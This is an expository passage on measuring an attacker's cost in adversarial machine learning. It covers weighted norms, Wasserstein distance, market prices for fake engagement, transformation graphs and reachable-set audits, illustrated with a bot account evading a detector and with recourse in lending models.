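Researchers who want to keep the mathematics of norms can change the shape of the ball. Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, replace the usual limit on a change δ with

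‖Ωδ‖ₚ ≤ ε

where Ω is a matrix that the defender chooses. If Ω has entries only on its diagonal, each feature gets its own radius, ε divided by its entry, and the result is a weighted norm. The defender can also block changes to a feature altogether. Entries off the diagonal let features interact. One version uses the Mahalanobis distance, which is shorter for changes that follow the correlations in the data. Take two features with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Raising both by one unit has a length of about 1.05, while raising one and lowering the other has a length of 3.16.

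This helped against at least one attack on real files. Erdemir and colleagues tested malicious-PDF detectors against a tool that adds, removes and swaps objects in PDFs. An ordinary network withstood 11.1% of the attacks, one trained with a uniform L2 ball withstood 87.4%, and one trained with correlations from harmless files withstood 92.9%.

None of these weights measures the attacker's cost, though. A correlation shows which combinations are common, but a rare combination may be easy to produce. Erdemir and colleagues also tried weights based on how strongly each feature is associated with the label. They gave the most informative features the *largest* radius, to train the model to resist changes where they would do most damage. Other researchers, whose work Kireev and colleagues review, gave the largest radius to the *least* informative features, to find changes that a person would overlook.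 Neither choice depends on the attacker's cost. Any choice of Ω also gives a change and its reverse the same length.

The Wasserstein distance changes more than the shape of the ball. It treats an image as a quantity of brightness spread over pixels and measures the effort of moving that brightness around. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, define it as

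W(x, x′) = min over Π of Σ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ

Πᵢⱼ is the amount moved from pixel i to pixel j, Cᵢⱼ is the cost of moving one unit between them, and the movements must turn x into x′ exactly. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is a large change under the usual norms but a small one here, because everything moves only one pixel. Making every pixel slightly greyer is a small change under L-infinity but can be a large one here, because brightness may have to move across half the image. Moving a tenth of an image's brightness by one pixel was enough to cut a standard image classifier's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%.

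Training on such attacks raised accuracy under attack back to 76%, but that figure is probably too high. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) found that the approximate projection in Wong and colleagues' attack returned images well inside the permitted distance, so the attack was much weaker than the limit allowed.

The definition itself is the obstacle for accounts and payments, because it requires x and x′ to have the same total. Wong and colleagues therefore rescale every input to sum to 1. If the owner of the bot account buys one reply and one batch of likes, r and b both go from 1 to 2. Rescaling makes the account look the same as before, so the distance is 0 even though the owner has paid $5.

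### Ranking costs without a price list

Security experts often know that one change is harder than another without knowing the price of either. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, turn that kind of knowledge into numbers. They list five factors for the expert to consider:

- Economic cost is what the attacker has to buy. A new domain name is cheaper than a new server.
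- Functionality is what the attack loses. A website that secretly mines cryptocurrency in visitors' browsers can't drop the function that does the mining without losing its income.
- Suspiciousness is the risk of standing out, for example by tweeting more than 99% of users do.
- Monotonicity is the difference between raising and lowering a feature, as with malware code that is easier to add than to remove.
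- The attack seed is the example the attacker starts from. Hiding something malicious in a harmless file involves different costs from disguising a malicious one.

The first three are reasons why a change costs something. Monotonicity and the attack seed describe how that cost varies, so they are reasons to set a separate rate for each direction and to make rates depend on the starting record. Suspiciousness looks the hardest to put in dollars, but Kireev and colleagues suggest using the expected loss. If an edit adds a 5% risk of losing a $100 account, it costs $5 on top of its price.

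The expert then puts each feature into one of four categories, once for increases and once for decreases. The category sets how far the attacker may move the feature, as an interval around its current value:

xⱼ′ must lie between xⱼ − lⱼ and xⱼ + hⱼ

To test a model against an attacker who adds up costs, Chen and colleagues turn the intervals into weights in inverse proportion. Half the room to move means twice the price per unit. One of their settings looks like this, with all features rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

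| Category | Example | Largest change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | writing a loop in a program another way | 0.08 | 1 |
| Low | registering another domain | 0.04 | 2 |
| Medium | renting another server | 0.02 | 4 |
| High | a change that cripples or exposes the attack | 0 | infinite |

They applied the categories to 25 features of spam links on Twitter. One feature is the number of domains that share the servers hosting the malicious pages. Lowering this number is a high-cost change because the spammer would need more "bulletproof" hosting, from providers that tolerate criminal content, while raising it costs almost nothing.

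The conversion to weights isn't always exact. In another group of settings, the intervals are in the ratio 3:2:1:1, which implies weights of 1, 1.5, 3 and 3. Chen and colleagues used 1, 2, 3 and 3, so the weight on their simulated attacker's low-cost changes was a third too high.

Intervals and weights also describe different attackers. In the table, pushing a feature to its limit costs 0.08 in every category except high, since 0.08 × 1, 0.04 × 2 and 0.02 × 4 all equal 0.08. The intervals don't limit how many features the attacker changes. All 25 features have at least one direction that isn't high-cost, so an attacker could stay within every interval and still reach a total cost of up to 25 × 0.08 = 2 units. Kireev and colleagues object to limits on separate features because an attacker's budget applies to the total. Chen and colleagues measure the total when they test their models, but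 they train them against the intervals.

A more basic limitation is that the ranking gives only an order. Nothing about domains and servers shows that a server should count exactly twice as much as a domain. Chen and colleagues tuned the widths, trying 19 combinations to find a good balance between accuracy and robustness.

### What attackers actually pay

Market prices supply the missing ratios. In 2018 Kulynych and colleagues found online services that charged about $2 to write a tweet or reply and about $0.025 for a like or retweet. The ratio is 80 to 1, whereas the largest finite ratio among Chen and colleagues' weights is 4 to 1. Chen and colleagues also rate lowering an account's tweet count as a negligible cost, while Kulynych and colleagues assume that the attacker can hire someone to write tweets but not to delete them.

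Kulynych and colleagues used these prices to model an attacker who could raise only the four features on sale, and found attacks that evaded their bot detector for 70% of the accounts. The cheapest successful attack cost $35.70 on average, ranging from $0.02 to $281.60. When the detector had to be at least 75% confident that the account was human, only 19% of accounts could get through, at an average cost of $57.60.

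Those dollar figures have aged badly. The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index cites a price of €10 for 10,000 likes or 200 comments, from research in 2022, when a euro was worth about a dollar:

| Purchase | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| One like | $0.025 | €0.001 |
| One written reply or comment | $2 | €0.05 |
| Ratio | 80 to 1 | 50 to 1 |

Likes had become 25 times cheaper and comments 40 times cheaper. If a bulk-bought comment can replace a commissioned reply, and the prices of tweets and retweets followed the same trend, the average attack on that detector would have cost about $0.90 to $1.40. The ratio between the prices of likes and comments changed much less than the prices themselves, so a ranking of edits by cost may stay accurate for longer than the prices do.

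More recent evidence confirms that fake activity is cheap. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports an experiment in which NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence bought fake engagement on seven platforms between September and November 2025. The centre received more than 100,000 units for about €252, according to PPC Land's *Cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises*. That is about a quarter of a cent each, but the average covers everything the centre bought, so it can't be used as the price of a like.

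The best data now cover the price of the account itself. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) tracks what vendors charge each day to get a fake account through text-message verification, for more than 500 platforms and 197 countries. The University of Cambridge reports that the average price over the year to July 2025 was $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. On Facebook, an account verified in a cheap country can post about any other country, so an attacker rarely has to pay the high price. WhatsApp and Telegram display the phone number, which reveals the account's country, and their account prices rose by an average of 15% and 12%, respectively, in the month before national elections. A single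 fixed price for verifying an account would miss these differences between countries, platforms and dates.

A listed price also assumes that the purchase works. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's service succeeded 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. If attempts are independent and the vendor gives no refunds, the expected price of one success is

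listed price / probability of success

so the first vendor's real price is nearly five times its listed one. Removal after the purchase has the same effect. PPC Land reports that VKontakte, a Russian social network, removed 96% of the fake accounts in the NATO experiment, so an attacker who needs one to survive would have to buy about 25. Most of the other platforms still had the majority of theirs four weeks later. Platforms can therefore raise an attacker's costs without touching the classifier.

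Many edits have no market price. For edits to language-model prompts, for instance, researchers have instead measured how improbable the resulting text is and how much computation it takes to find the edits.

### When the price is only a range

A defender who knows a price only roughly should use the low end of the estimate, because, as Kireev and colleagues point out, the defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs. If no assumed price exceeds the true one, the modeled attacker can afford everything the real attacker can, so a classifier that withstands the modeled attacker will also withstand the real one.

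Kulynych and colleagues' dollar figures are lower bounds on the attacker's cost. Their detector sorts each count into one of 20 ranges and uses only the range, so they priced a change as the cost of reaching the bottom of the new range. An attacker who doesn't know where that range begins will overshoot and pay more.

To see how much uncertain prices affect the result, the defender can solve the problem twice, once with all prices at their low end and once with all at their high end. Suppose a reply to the bot account costs between $1.50 and $2.50, verification between $4 and $7, and a batch of likes $3. Two replies and verification then cost $7 at the low prices and $12 at the high prices. Raising a price never makes the cheapest attack cheaper, so the minimal adversarial cost lies between those two figures.

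The range has to be worked out for more than one attack, because the attacker may have a cheaper option. If replies cost $1.50 each and verification costs $7, two replies plus verification cost $10, but six replies cost $9, so the attacker would skip verification.

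## Modifications as paths in a graph

None of the cost formulas so far can express the bot account's precondition for verification, because they price only the difference between the first input and the last. Kulynych and colleagues describe the individual edits instead and derive the total from them. They use a transformation graph,

G = (V, E, w)

V is the set of nodes, and each node is a complete valid input, such as an account with particular values of r, b and v. E is the set of edges. An edge from x to x′ means that a single allowed edit turns x into x′, and undoing the edit requires a separate edge in the other direction. The function w gives every edge a positive price. A sequence of edits is a path through the graph, and the cost of turning x into x′ is the total price of the cheapest path:

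C(x, x′) = min over paths from x to x′ of Σ w(xᵢ, xᵢ₊₁)

If no path exists, the attacker can't get from x to x′ at any price. Part of the graph for the bot account looks like this, with accounts written as (r, b, v):

| Account | Detector's total | Add a reply, $2 | Add likes, $3 | Get verified, $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0), the start | 2 | (2, 1, 0) | (1, 2, 0) | no edge |
| (2, 1, 0) | 3 | (3, 1, 0) | (2, 2, 0) | no edge |
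| (3, 1, 0) | 4 | (4, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 0) | (3, 1, 1) |
| (3, 1, 1) | 9, evades | (4, 1, 1) | (3, 2, 1) | no edge |
| (2, 1, 1) | 8, evades | (3, 1, 1) | (2, 2, 1) | no edge |

In the first two rows, a missing edge represents the precondition for verification. The account in the last row is a valid node, but no path leads to it from (1, 1, 0), so the attacker has to go through (3, 1, 0) and incur the cost of the second reply.

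An edge's cost can depend on the node where it starts, and one edge can change several features. The graph can therefore model the average number of likes per tweet, which costs more to raise on an account with more tweets and falls when the owner buys tweets without likes.

The detector determines which nodes count as successful attacks but is not part of the graph, so a defender can draw the graph once and test several detectors on it. Suppose the platform retrains its detector and verification now earns 3 points instead of 5. The edges and prices stay the same, but the cheapest successful path becomes three replies and verification, for $11. If the platform instead keeps the old detector and raises the precondition to r ≥ 5, the graph changes, and the cheapest attack is six replies, for $12.

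Several paths can lead to the same node, so the graph has far fewer nodes than there are sequences of edits. For example, two replies and a batch of likes produce the account (3, 2, 0) for $7 in any of three orders. In Kulynych and colleagues' toy example, the attacker can raise or lower an account's age and its number of replies by one, so each account has up to four edges. They give 4³⁰, or about 10¹⁸, as an upper bound on the number of nodes if each feature can move by at most 30 steps, but that is the number of sequences of 30 edits, and there are at most 61 × 61 = 3,721 different accounts. *XOXO* (2025), which studies attacks on AI coding assistants, instead makes every sequence of edits a separate node, so its graph is an infinite tree.

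The toy example also has an edge that makes an account one day younger, which no owner can do. A graph contains whatever edits its author includes, so the author still has to answer the questions about validity and capability before drawing it.

### Counting steps

Even a plain count of steps can be something that a distance between endpoints gets wrong. The real bot detector that Kulynych and colleagues attacked uses one-hot encoding for the 20 ranges of each numeric feature. Their graph has edges only between neighbouring ranges, and they set the price of an edge to the L1 distance between its two ends. A move to the next range turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, so each edge costs 2. Moving the number of replies from the third range to the sixth costs

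2 + 2 + 2 = 6

and half of that is the number of steps. The L1 distance between the first and last vectors is only 2, because they differ in just two positions. It would also be 2 for a move from the first range to the twentieth. The path and the direct distance use the same norm, and they differ only because the graph has no edge that skips a range.

A step is still a poor unit of effort, because the ranges hold roughly equal numbers of accounts and so vary greatly in width. At $2 a tweet, an account with 7 tweets needs one more, costing $2, to enter the next range. An account with 28 tweets needs another 28, costing $56, to enter the top range, which runs from 56 to 766. Kulynych and colleagues' dollar-priced version of the graph corrects for this by weighting the edges differently.

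### Rewriting rules

Nobody can list every node and edge of a realistic graph by hand. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019), in *TREANT*, a method for training decision trees, describe the attacker with a short list of rewriting rules and a budget K that all the rules share. Each rule has the form

if a ≤ x_f ≤ b, add any amount from δₗ to δᵤ to x_f, at price k

The interval from a to b is the precondition, f is the feature that the rule changes, and the interval from δₗ to δᵤ is the permitted size of the change. The attacker can apply the rules in any order and any number of times, provided the total cost stays within K. Each application is an edge in a transformation graph, so a few rules can define infinitely many edges.

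Rules can also express some familiar attackers. For example, if each feature has one rule that allows any change at a cost of 1, an attacker with a budget of K can change up to K features to any values.

Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese (2020), in *Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis*, give an example with the input (6, 8) and a budget of 10. One rule lowers feature 1 by up to 1 for a price of 5, provided that the feature is between 0 and 10. The other raises feature 2 by up to 1 for a price of 4, provided that it's between 5 and 10. Three edits would cost at least 12, so the attacker has these options:

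| Edits | Spent | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Lower feature 1 once | 5 | 5 to 6 | 8 |
| Lower feature 1 twice | 10 | 4 to 6 | 8 |
| Raise feature 2 once | 4 | 6 | 8 to 9 |
| Raise feature 2 twice | 8 | 6 | 8 to 10 |
| One of each | 9 | 5 to 6 | 8 to 9 |

The decision tree in the example first tests whether feature 2 is at most 10, then whether feature 1 is at most 5. It classifies (6, 8) correctly. Lowering feature 1 to 5 changes the classification, so the minimal adversarial cost is 5.

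Each use of a rule incurs its full cost, however small the change. Lowering feature 1 by 0.2 costs as much as lowering it by 1, and lowering it by 1.2 costs twice as much. This suits purchases that come in fixed units. A weighted L1 cost would instead be proportional to the size of the change.

The rules have one limitation that matters for the bot account. A precondition can refer only to the feature that the rule changes, so "get verified if r is at least 3" isn't a legal rule. Calzavara and colleagues' 2020 method has a way around this, because it accepts an attacker written as an ordinary program. Their program for the example picks a rule at random, checks the precondition and the remaining budget, makes the change, subtracts the price, and then either repeats or stops. The line for verification would be

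if v = 0 and r ≥ 3 and K ≥ 5, then set v to 1 and subtract 5 from K

### Separate intervals and a shared budget

Chen and colleagues use intervals to limit how much each feature can change. When the attacker has to choose between changes, these intervals do not have the "same expressiveness" as the rewriting rules, although Chen and colleagues state twice that they do.

For the input (6, 8), an attacker with $5 can either lower feature 1 to 5 or raise feature 2 to 9, because each change costs $5. The attacker can produce (5, 8) or (6, 9), but not (5, 9), which would cost $10. Intervals that allow both attacks must contain 5 and 6 for feature 1 and 8 and 9 for feature 2, so they also allow (5, 9). If the attacker could change any of 20 features this way but only had money for one change, they could produce 20 altered inputs, while intervals wide enough to cover those inputs would allow more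 than a million.

Suppose a detector passes an input only if feature 1 is at most 5 and feature 2 is at least 9. The detector withstands this attacker, but a test based on the intervals would report a successful attack. A defender who trains against the intervals would therefore protect the model from attacks that this attacker can't carry out. Chen and colleagues found that wider intervals generally lowered accuracy and caused more false alarms, and didn't always make the model more robust.

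They let the intervals depend on the input. In one of their examples, if the model is more than 90% confident that the input is malicious, the attacker can only raise a feature, and otherwise can move it by 10% either way. Rewriting rules have no equivalent. But any given input still has only one interval per feature, so the intervals still can't express the either-or choice.

The claim holds in a narrower sense. A decision tree tests one feature at a time, and an interval can correctly describe whether the attacker can push an input past one particular threshold. Intervals can fail when an attack has to pass several thresholds on different features. Chen and colleagues seem partly aware of this, since they say that limits linking several features need a different training algorithm, and they leave total budgets for each type of cost to future work. They prefer intervals for speed, because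 finding every combination of rules within the attacker's budget usually requires enumeration.

### Text, code and other discrete data

Most attacks on text are already graph searches. *TextAttack* (2020), a software library, builds each attack from a transformation that proposes changed texts, constraints that reject some of them, a goal and a search method. The transformation and the constraints define the graph, and the goal determines which nodes are successful. Unlike with the bot account, the constraints compare each candidate with the original text, so whether a sentence is an allowed node depends on which text the attacker starts from.

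These graphs are enormous. If a text has W words and each has T possible synonyms, the attacker can produce

(T + 1)^W − 1

changed texts, as Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, note. For 20 words with 5 synonyms each, that is about 3.7 × 10¹⁵. They allowed each word to change only once, which stops a chain of near-synonyms from drifting far from the original word.

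Their experiments also show that the choice of graph can affect an attack's success more than the choice of search method. They attacked BERT, a language model from 2018, on Yelp reviews with a greedy search that makes the most damaging replacement at each step. The attack succeeded on 39.5% of reviews when the replacements were words with similar vectors, and on 93.2% when they came from HowNet, a database of word meanings. Ten search methods using the similar-vector replacements had success rates between 29.9% and 47.2%. The HowNet graph is looser and may include texts that no longer mean the same thing, so its higher success rate doesn't prove that BERT was weaker than the lower rate suggested.

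*Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) defines similar rewriting rules for text. Each rule replaces a matching piece of text and has its own limit on how often the attacker can use it. For example, deleting up to two minor words from "They are at school" gives four possible texts, including the original. These separate limits have the same weakness as separate intervals, because an attacker who is allowed one synonym replacement and one spelling change can always make both.

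Zhang and colleagues also don't let one replacement alter the result of another. If one synonym replacement and one swap of neighbouring vowels are allowed, "nice" can become "pleasant", but "pleasant" can't then become "plaesant". In an ordinary transformation graph, the second edit would be another edge.

Kulynych and colleagues apply the same approach to network traffic, where the person making the changes wants privacy. An observer may be able to work out from encrypted traffic which website a user is visiting. The user can confuse the observer's classifier by adding dummy packets, but can't remove packets without damaging the page. Each node is a record of the traffic, and each edge adds one packet at a cost of 1. The path cost therefore equals the number of added packets, which no simple distance between the classifier's feature vectors would give, because the features are running packet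 totals interpolated at 100 points.

The cost of an edit also depends on what counts as one edit. *NatGVD* (2025) tested code rewrites that keep a program working but hide a vulnerability from a detector. Applying a rewrite in many places took 319% more character edits on average, and combining several rewrites took 65% more. The same attacks would therefore rank differently if cost were measured per rewrite rather than per character.

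Recent work often keeps the shared budget but simplifies the prices. *ATEX-CF* (2026) looks for small changes to a network of linked items that alter a model's prediction, in order to explain the prediction. It charges 1 for deleting a link and C for adding one:

C · (links added) + (links deleted) ≤ budget

With a budget of 20, it tries values of C from 0.5 to 21. At 21, a single addition exceeds the budget, so only deletions are possible. *From Attack Success to Attack Severity* (2026) considers changes to the stored records of AI agents. It fixes a finite list of permitted edits in advance, checks that each result is valid, and limits the attacker to three edits, all counted equally.

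### A toolkit for many kinds of input

*URET* (Eykholt, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents a general toolkit based on the graph view. The user supplies the edits and the constraints, and the software explores the graph from a given input, creating nodes only as it reaches them because a complete graph would be far too large. For internet domain names alone, the paper's formula gives about 6 × 10⁹⁸ nodes.

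The user can also supply a function that repairs dependent fields after every edit. For example, the function would update a bot account's stored total after each purchase.

Eykholt and colleagues tried the toolkit on three kinds of data:

- On mortgage applications, changing at most two fields reversed the decisions of five models in 58% to 100% of cases with the most thorough ranking of edits.
- On domain names, changing at most three characters fooled a detector of names generated by malware, or made it flag an ordinary name, in 85% of cases.
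- On 93 malicious programs, at most three changes to each file produced 38 that evaded a malware classifier.

For comparison, in the experiment on domain names, Eykholt and colleagues first used PGD to find a feature vector that fooled the detector, then searched for edits that would bring a real domain name close to it. The success rate fell from 85% to 56%, and the average time rose from 0.36 to 22.8 seconds per name. They suggest that some target vectors didn't correspond to any domain name the edits could produce.

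The toolkit limits the number of edits and by default counts them all equally. In the mortgage experiments, the seven fields it could change included age, gender, race, the underwriter and the length of the loan. Asking for a different loan length is ordinary and giving a false age is a lie the lender may discover, but each counts as one edit. The results therefore show how sensitive the models are to these fields, but give little information about what a borrower would have to do or pay.

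### How large to make each edit

A graph search needs a limited number of edges at each node, but a feature such as a transaction amount can take almost any value. The usual solution is to allow only values on a grid. Kireev and colleagues point out that a coarser grid makes the search easier but can miss cheaper attacks.

In the bot account example, suppose the defender's graph lets the owner buy replies only in groups of four, for $8. The cheapest attack in the graph is then four replies and verification, for $13, but the real attacker still pays $9. Leaving possible inputs out of the grid can only raise the estimated minimal adversarial cost, and overestimating that cost is the dangerous error for a defender.

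Grouping values into ranges can instead lead to underestimates of an attack's cost, as in Kulynych and colleagues' dollar-priced graph, whose path costs are lower bounds. Their detector can't distinguish values within a range, so treating them as one node doesn't hide any attacks. But a new detector with different ranges would need new nodes.

Working with continuous values and rounding at the end is a risky alternative, even for images, whose pixels are whole numbers. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) tested 20 tools for attacking image classifiers and found that, for 14 of them, some successful attacks stopped working once the pixel values were rounded to whole numbers.

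For some neural networks, it's possible to bound the error from searching only a grid of inputs. Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, use edits that move one feature by a fixed step τ, and measure cost by distance. They assume that the network's confidence in any class changes by at most ħ per unit of distance, a property called Lipschitz continuity. If every input lies within a distance ρ of a grid point, the network's confidence in each class differs by at most ħρ between the two. So if the correct class leads by more than 2ħρ at a grid point, the network also classifies every input within ρ of that point correctly. Under the Lipschitz assumption, the lowest attack cost on the grid is close to the true minimum, with an error that depends on τ.

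The guarantee can require a lot of computation. A network whose confidence changes faster needs a smaller step, and halving the step for 20 features multiplies the number of grid points by about a million.

Decision trees don't satisfy the assumption, because their output jumps at each threshold. But they allow a better grid, because their output is constant between thresholds. When Calzavara and colleagues enumerate attacks on a set of trees, they split each permitted change at the trees' thresholds and try one value from each part, along with the end points of the rules. In their example with the input (6, 8), the only threshold for feature 1 is 5, so a few values can represent every number between 5 and 6. This enumeration misses no relevant attack, but the defender must compute a new grid each time they retrain the trees.

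## Which inputs an attacker can reach

A list of edits doesn't show whether an attack exists. The defender also has to work out where sequences of those edits can lead. The reachable set of an input x contains every input that some allowed sequence can produce from it. If C(x, x′) is the price of the cheapest path, the reachable sets without and with a budget of B are

R(x) = { x′ : C(x, x′) is finite }

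R_B(x) = { x′ : C(x, x′) ≤ B }

An attack within the budget exists exactly when R_B(x) contains an input that the classifier gets wrong.

For the bot account, which starts at (1, 1, 0), these sets are small enough to list by hand:

| Batches of likes bought | Other purchases possible with $8 | Other purchases possible with $9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 4 replies | 0 to 4 replies, or 2 replies and verification |
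| 1 | 0 to 2 replies | 0 to 3 replies |
| 2 | 0 or 1 reply | 0 or 1 reply |
| 3 | too expensive | none |
| Accounts within reach | 10 | 13 |

With $8, the attacker can reach 10 accounts, including the starting one. None of them evades, because the attacker gets at most 6 points, by buying four replies. A ninth dollar adds three accounts, and one of them, (3, 1, 1), evades with 9 points.

Other evading accounts are out of reach on a $9 budget, for different reasons. The account (2, 1, 1) is valid, but no path leads to it, so its cost is infinite at any prices. The account (7, 1, 0) can be reached with six more replies, but they cost $12. If the price of a reply fell to $1.50, this account would cost $9 and be within budget.

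### One-way edits and dead ends

The owner of the bot account can't remove replies or likes, or give up verification, so every edit is one-way. A one-way edit always shrinks the reachable set R(x), because the attacker can't return to the earlier state. No edit can enlarge R(x), since anything the attacker can reach afterwards was already reachable through that edit. This is true even of the second reply, which unlocks verification, because the verified account was in R(x) from the start.

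Some edits are possible only after others, so a search for attacks has to continue through accounts that don't evade detection, such as (3, 1, 0). An edit needed for evasion may first become available at one of these accounts.

An attacker with a limited budget can spend their way into a dead end. Suppose the attacker has $9 and first buys a batch of likes, which leaves $6 and an account with 3 points. Two replies and verification would cost $9, and five replies would cost $10, so the attack has failed even though the account is one point closer to the threshold. With $9 left, the attacker could still succeed from the same account. A program that lists R_B(x) therefore has to record both each account it reaches and the lowest cost of reaching it.

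### What a complete list proves

The list for $8 proves that the minimal adversarial cost is more than $8. The list is complete because every edit costs at least $2, so an $8 budget allows at most four edits, and the table covers every affordable sequence. The proof holds only for this detector and these edits.

A partial search that finds no attack doesn't prove that none exists. If an attacker can reach 13 accounts with $9, a search of 12 of them could miss the one that evades. Most attack software stops after a set number of steps or minutes, so when it fails, the defender learns only that that search failed.

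### Reachable sets for people refused a loan

Some of the best-developed methods for listing reachable sets come from research on recourse, a person's ability to reverse an unfavourable decision by changing their own features. In *Prediction Without Preclusion*, Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023) wanted to find people whom a lending model would refuse whatever they did.

They illustrate the problem with two yes-or-no features, whether someone has applied before and whether they are at least 60. Both can only change from no to yes, so an applicant with two noes can reach all four combinations, while one with two yeses can't change either feature. In the made-up data, the most accurate classifier rejects only applicants with two yeses, which leaves 42 people with no way to get a loan, including 15 who would have repaid it.

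For a real dataset, the user writes down which changes are possible, including rules that link features. For example, two more years of account history also make a person two years older. These rules define an action set A(x), and the reachable set is

R_A(x) = { x + a : a in A(x) }

A solver finds the smallest change, measured in L1, that obeys the rules. The program adds the result to a list, forbids that change and runs the solver again. When the solver proves that no other change is possible, the list is complete.

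Listing every reachable combination would be far too slow for dozens of features at once, so the program splits the features into groups, with no rule linking features in different groups. Two groups with 100 reachable combinations each have 10,000 combinations together, but the solver has to find only 200. People who differ only in features that nobody can change can also share a list.

An attacker's budget complicates this shortcut because spending on one feature leaves less for the others. Kothari and colleagues' check has no budget, but a defender could add one by storing the lowest cost of each partial result. For the bot account, replies and verification form one group, with six combinations that cost $9 or less, and likes form another, with four options. Pairing the two groups gives 24 accounts, and 13 of them cost $9 or less in total, the same 13 as before.

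An action, like the penalty rules for feature vectors, doesn't record the order of the edits. The rule "v = 0 or r ≥ 3" still gives the correct reachable set for the bot account, but only because the owner can't delete replies. If the owner could delete them, they could get verified and then remove the extra replies, ending at (1, 1, 1), which the rule excludes. The user would have to work out the effect of such sequences before writing the rules.

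### Testing any model, and when to abstain

Like a transformation graph, the list doesn't depend on the classifier. An auditor can therefore use it to test any model, even one whose inner workings are secret, by asking for its prediction on every input in the list. There are three possible answers:

- Yes, if the model gives the desired decision for at least one input in the list.
- No, if the list is complete and the model refuses every input in it.
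- Abstain, if the model refuses every input in the list but the list is incomplete.

To save time, an auditor can start with partial lists and complete them only for the people on whom the method abstains.

Sometimes an attacker can reach an input that gets the decision they want from any sufficiently accurate model. Suppose that 5% of the borrowers in a dataset who repaid have features that a certain applicant could reach. A model that wrongly rejects fewer than 5% of the borrowers who repaid must accept at least one of the reachable ones, so the applicant can get a loan by copying that person's features. Kothari and colleagues prove this in general for recourse, but it applies equally to attackers. If 5% of the genuine accounts in a dataset are within $9 of a bot account, then the bot can evade any detector that flags fewer than 5% of genuine accounts for $9 or less. To prevent this, the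 detector must flag more genuine accounts or use features that are harder to change.

Their experiments used three credit datasets and three types of model. The table gives the percentage of rejected applicants for whom no possible change would have led to approval:

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Boosted trees (XGBoost) | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home-equity credit | 22.2 | 22.3 | 31.3 |
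| German credit | 7.4 | 7.1 | 28.6 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 15.6 | 16.5 | 0.2 |

On the FICO data, the boosted trees and the random forest were almost equally accurate, yet the random forest left many more people without recourse.

Kothari and colleagues also tested two existing tools for suggesting changes to rejected applicants. On the FICO data with boosted trees, DiCE suggested an impossible change to 42.1% of applicants and found nothing for another 42.7%, though a workable change existed for about half of that second group. AR, a tool for linear models, can prove that no solution exists, but it can't handle rules that link features. With only simple rules for single features, it appeared to find a workable change for about 99% of the applicants whom the logistic regression had rejected, but under the full rules 22.2% had none.

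### The same list for an attacker

A bot owner who wants a bot to pass as human and an applicant who wants a loan both start from a refusal, and each can succeed only if their reachable set contains an accepted input. If it contains none, the result is good in bot detection, because the bot can't get through, but bad in lending, because a person is shut out.

Both auditors can be more confident in a finding that no attack or recourse exists if they allow too many changes rather than too few. Kothari and colleagues use only constraints that apply to everyone, such as the fact that nobody gets younger. Real applicants face further constraints, so anyone with no recourse under the loose rules has none in reality. Assuming low prices for an attacker's changes is the same precaution. To show that an attack or recourse does exist, auditors must instead exclude impossible changes, because an attack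 or advice to an applicant is useful only if the person concerned can make every change in it.

### When the list is too long

Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Responsiveness Verification*, replace the complete list with a random sample, which also allows for continuous features and for side effects that involve chance. They estimate a model's responsiveness, the probability that a randomly chosen feasible change leads to the target decision. If no change in a sample of n does so, the auditor can conclude that this probability is below τ, with an error rate of at most α, provided that

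n > log α / log(1 − τ)

With α = 0.05 and τ = 0.1, a sample of 29 is enough. Random sampling is an efficient way to show that successful changes are rare, but an attacker doesn't choose changes at random. Of the 13 accounts within reach on a $9 budget, one (7.7%) evades the bot detector. A test with a 10% threshold could therefore correctly certify the detector as unresponsive even though an attacker would still evade it for $9.

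Cheon and colleagues also tried four ways of choosing a bot detector from a pool of models, using a threshold of 5%. AUC is a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing:

| How they chose the detector | Predictions that bots could change, as reported | Actual | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring manipulation | 63.0% | 60.0% | 0.763 |
| Using only features that bots can't change | 0% | 0% | 0.570 |
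| Checking a convex relaxation of the reachable set | 0% | 57.1% | 0.754 |
| Checking the exact rules | 9.9% | 9.9% | 0.727 |

A convex relaxation simplifies the calculation by filling the gaps between reachable inputs. Like a norm ball, it can therefore include impossible values, such as 1.2 verifications. Here it made a detector look perfectly safe when bots could change most of its predictions. This is surprising because a relaxation normally adds inputs, which shouldn't hide an attack. Perhaps the extra inputs lowered the share of inputs that evade the detector. Checking for a single evading input would avoid this problem but might raise false alarms about inputs that can't exist.

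Even a complete list covers only one starting input. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (Lawless, Weng and colleagues, 2025) checks a whole group at once, such as every possible account with certain unchangeable features. Its method, ReVer, looks for the largest box of feature values in which nobody can obtain the desired decision. The proof relies on Farkas' lemma, which states that a set of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when a weighted sum of them, with non-negative weights, gives a contradiction such as 0 ≤ −1.

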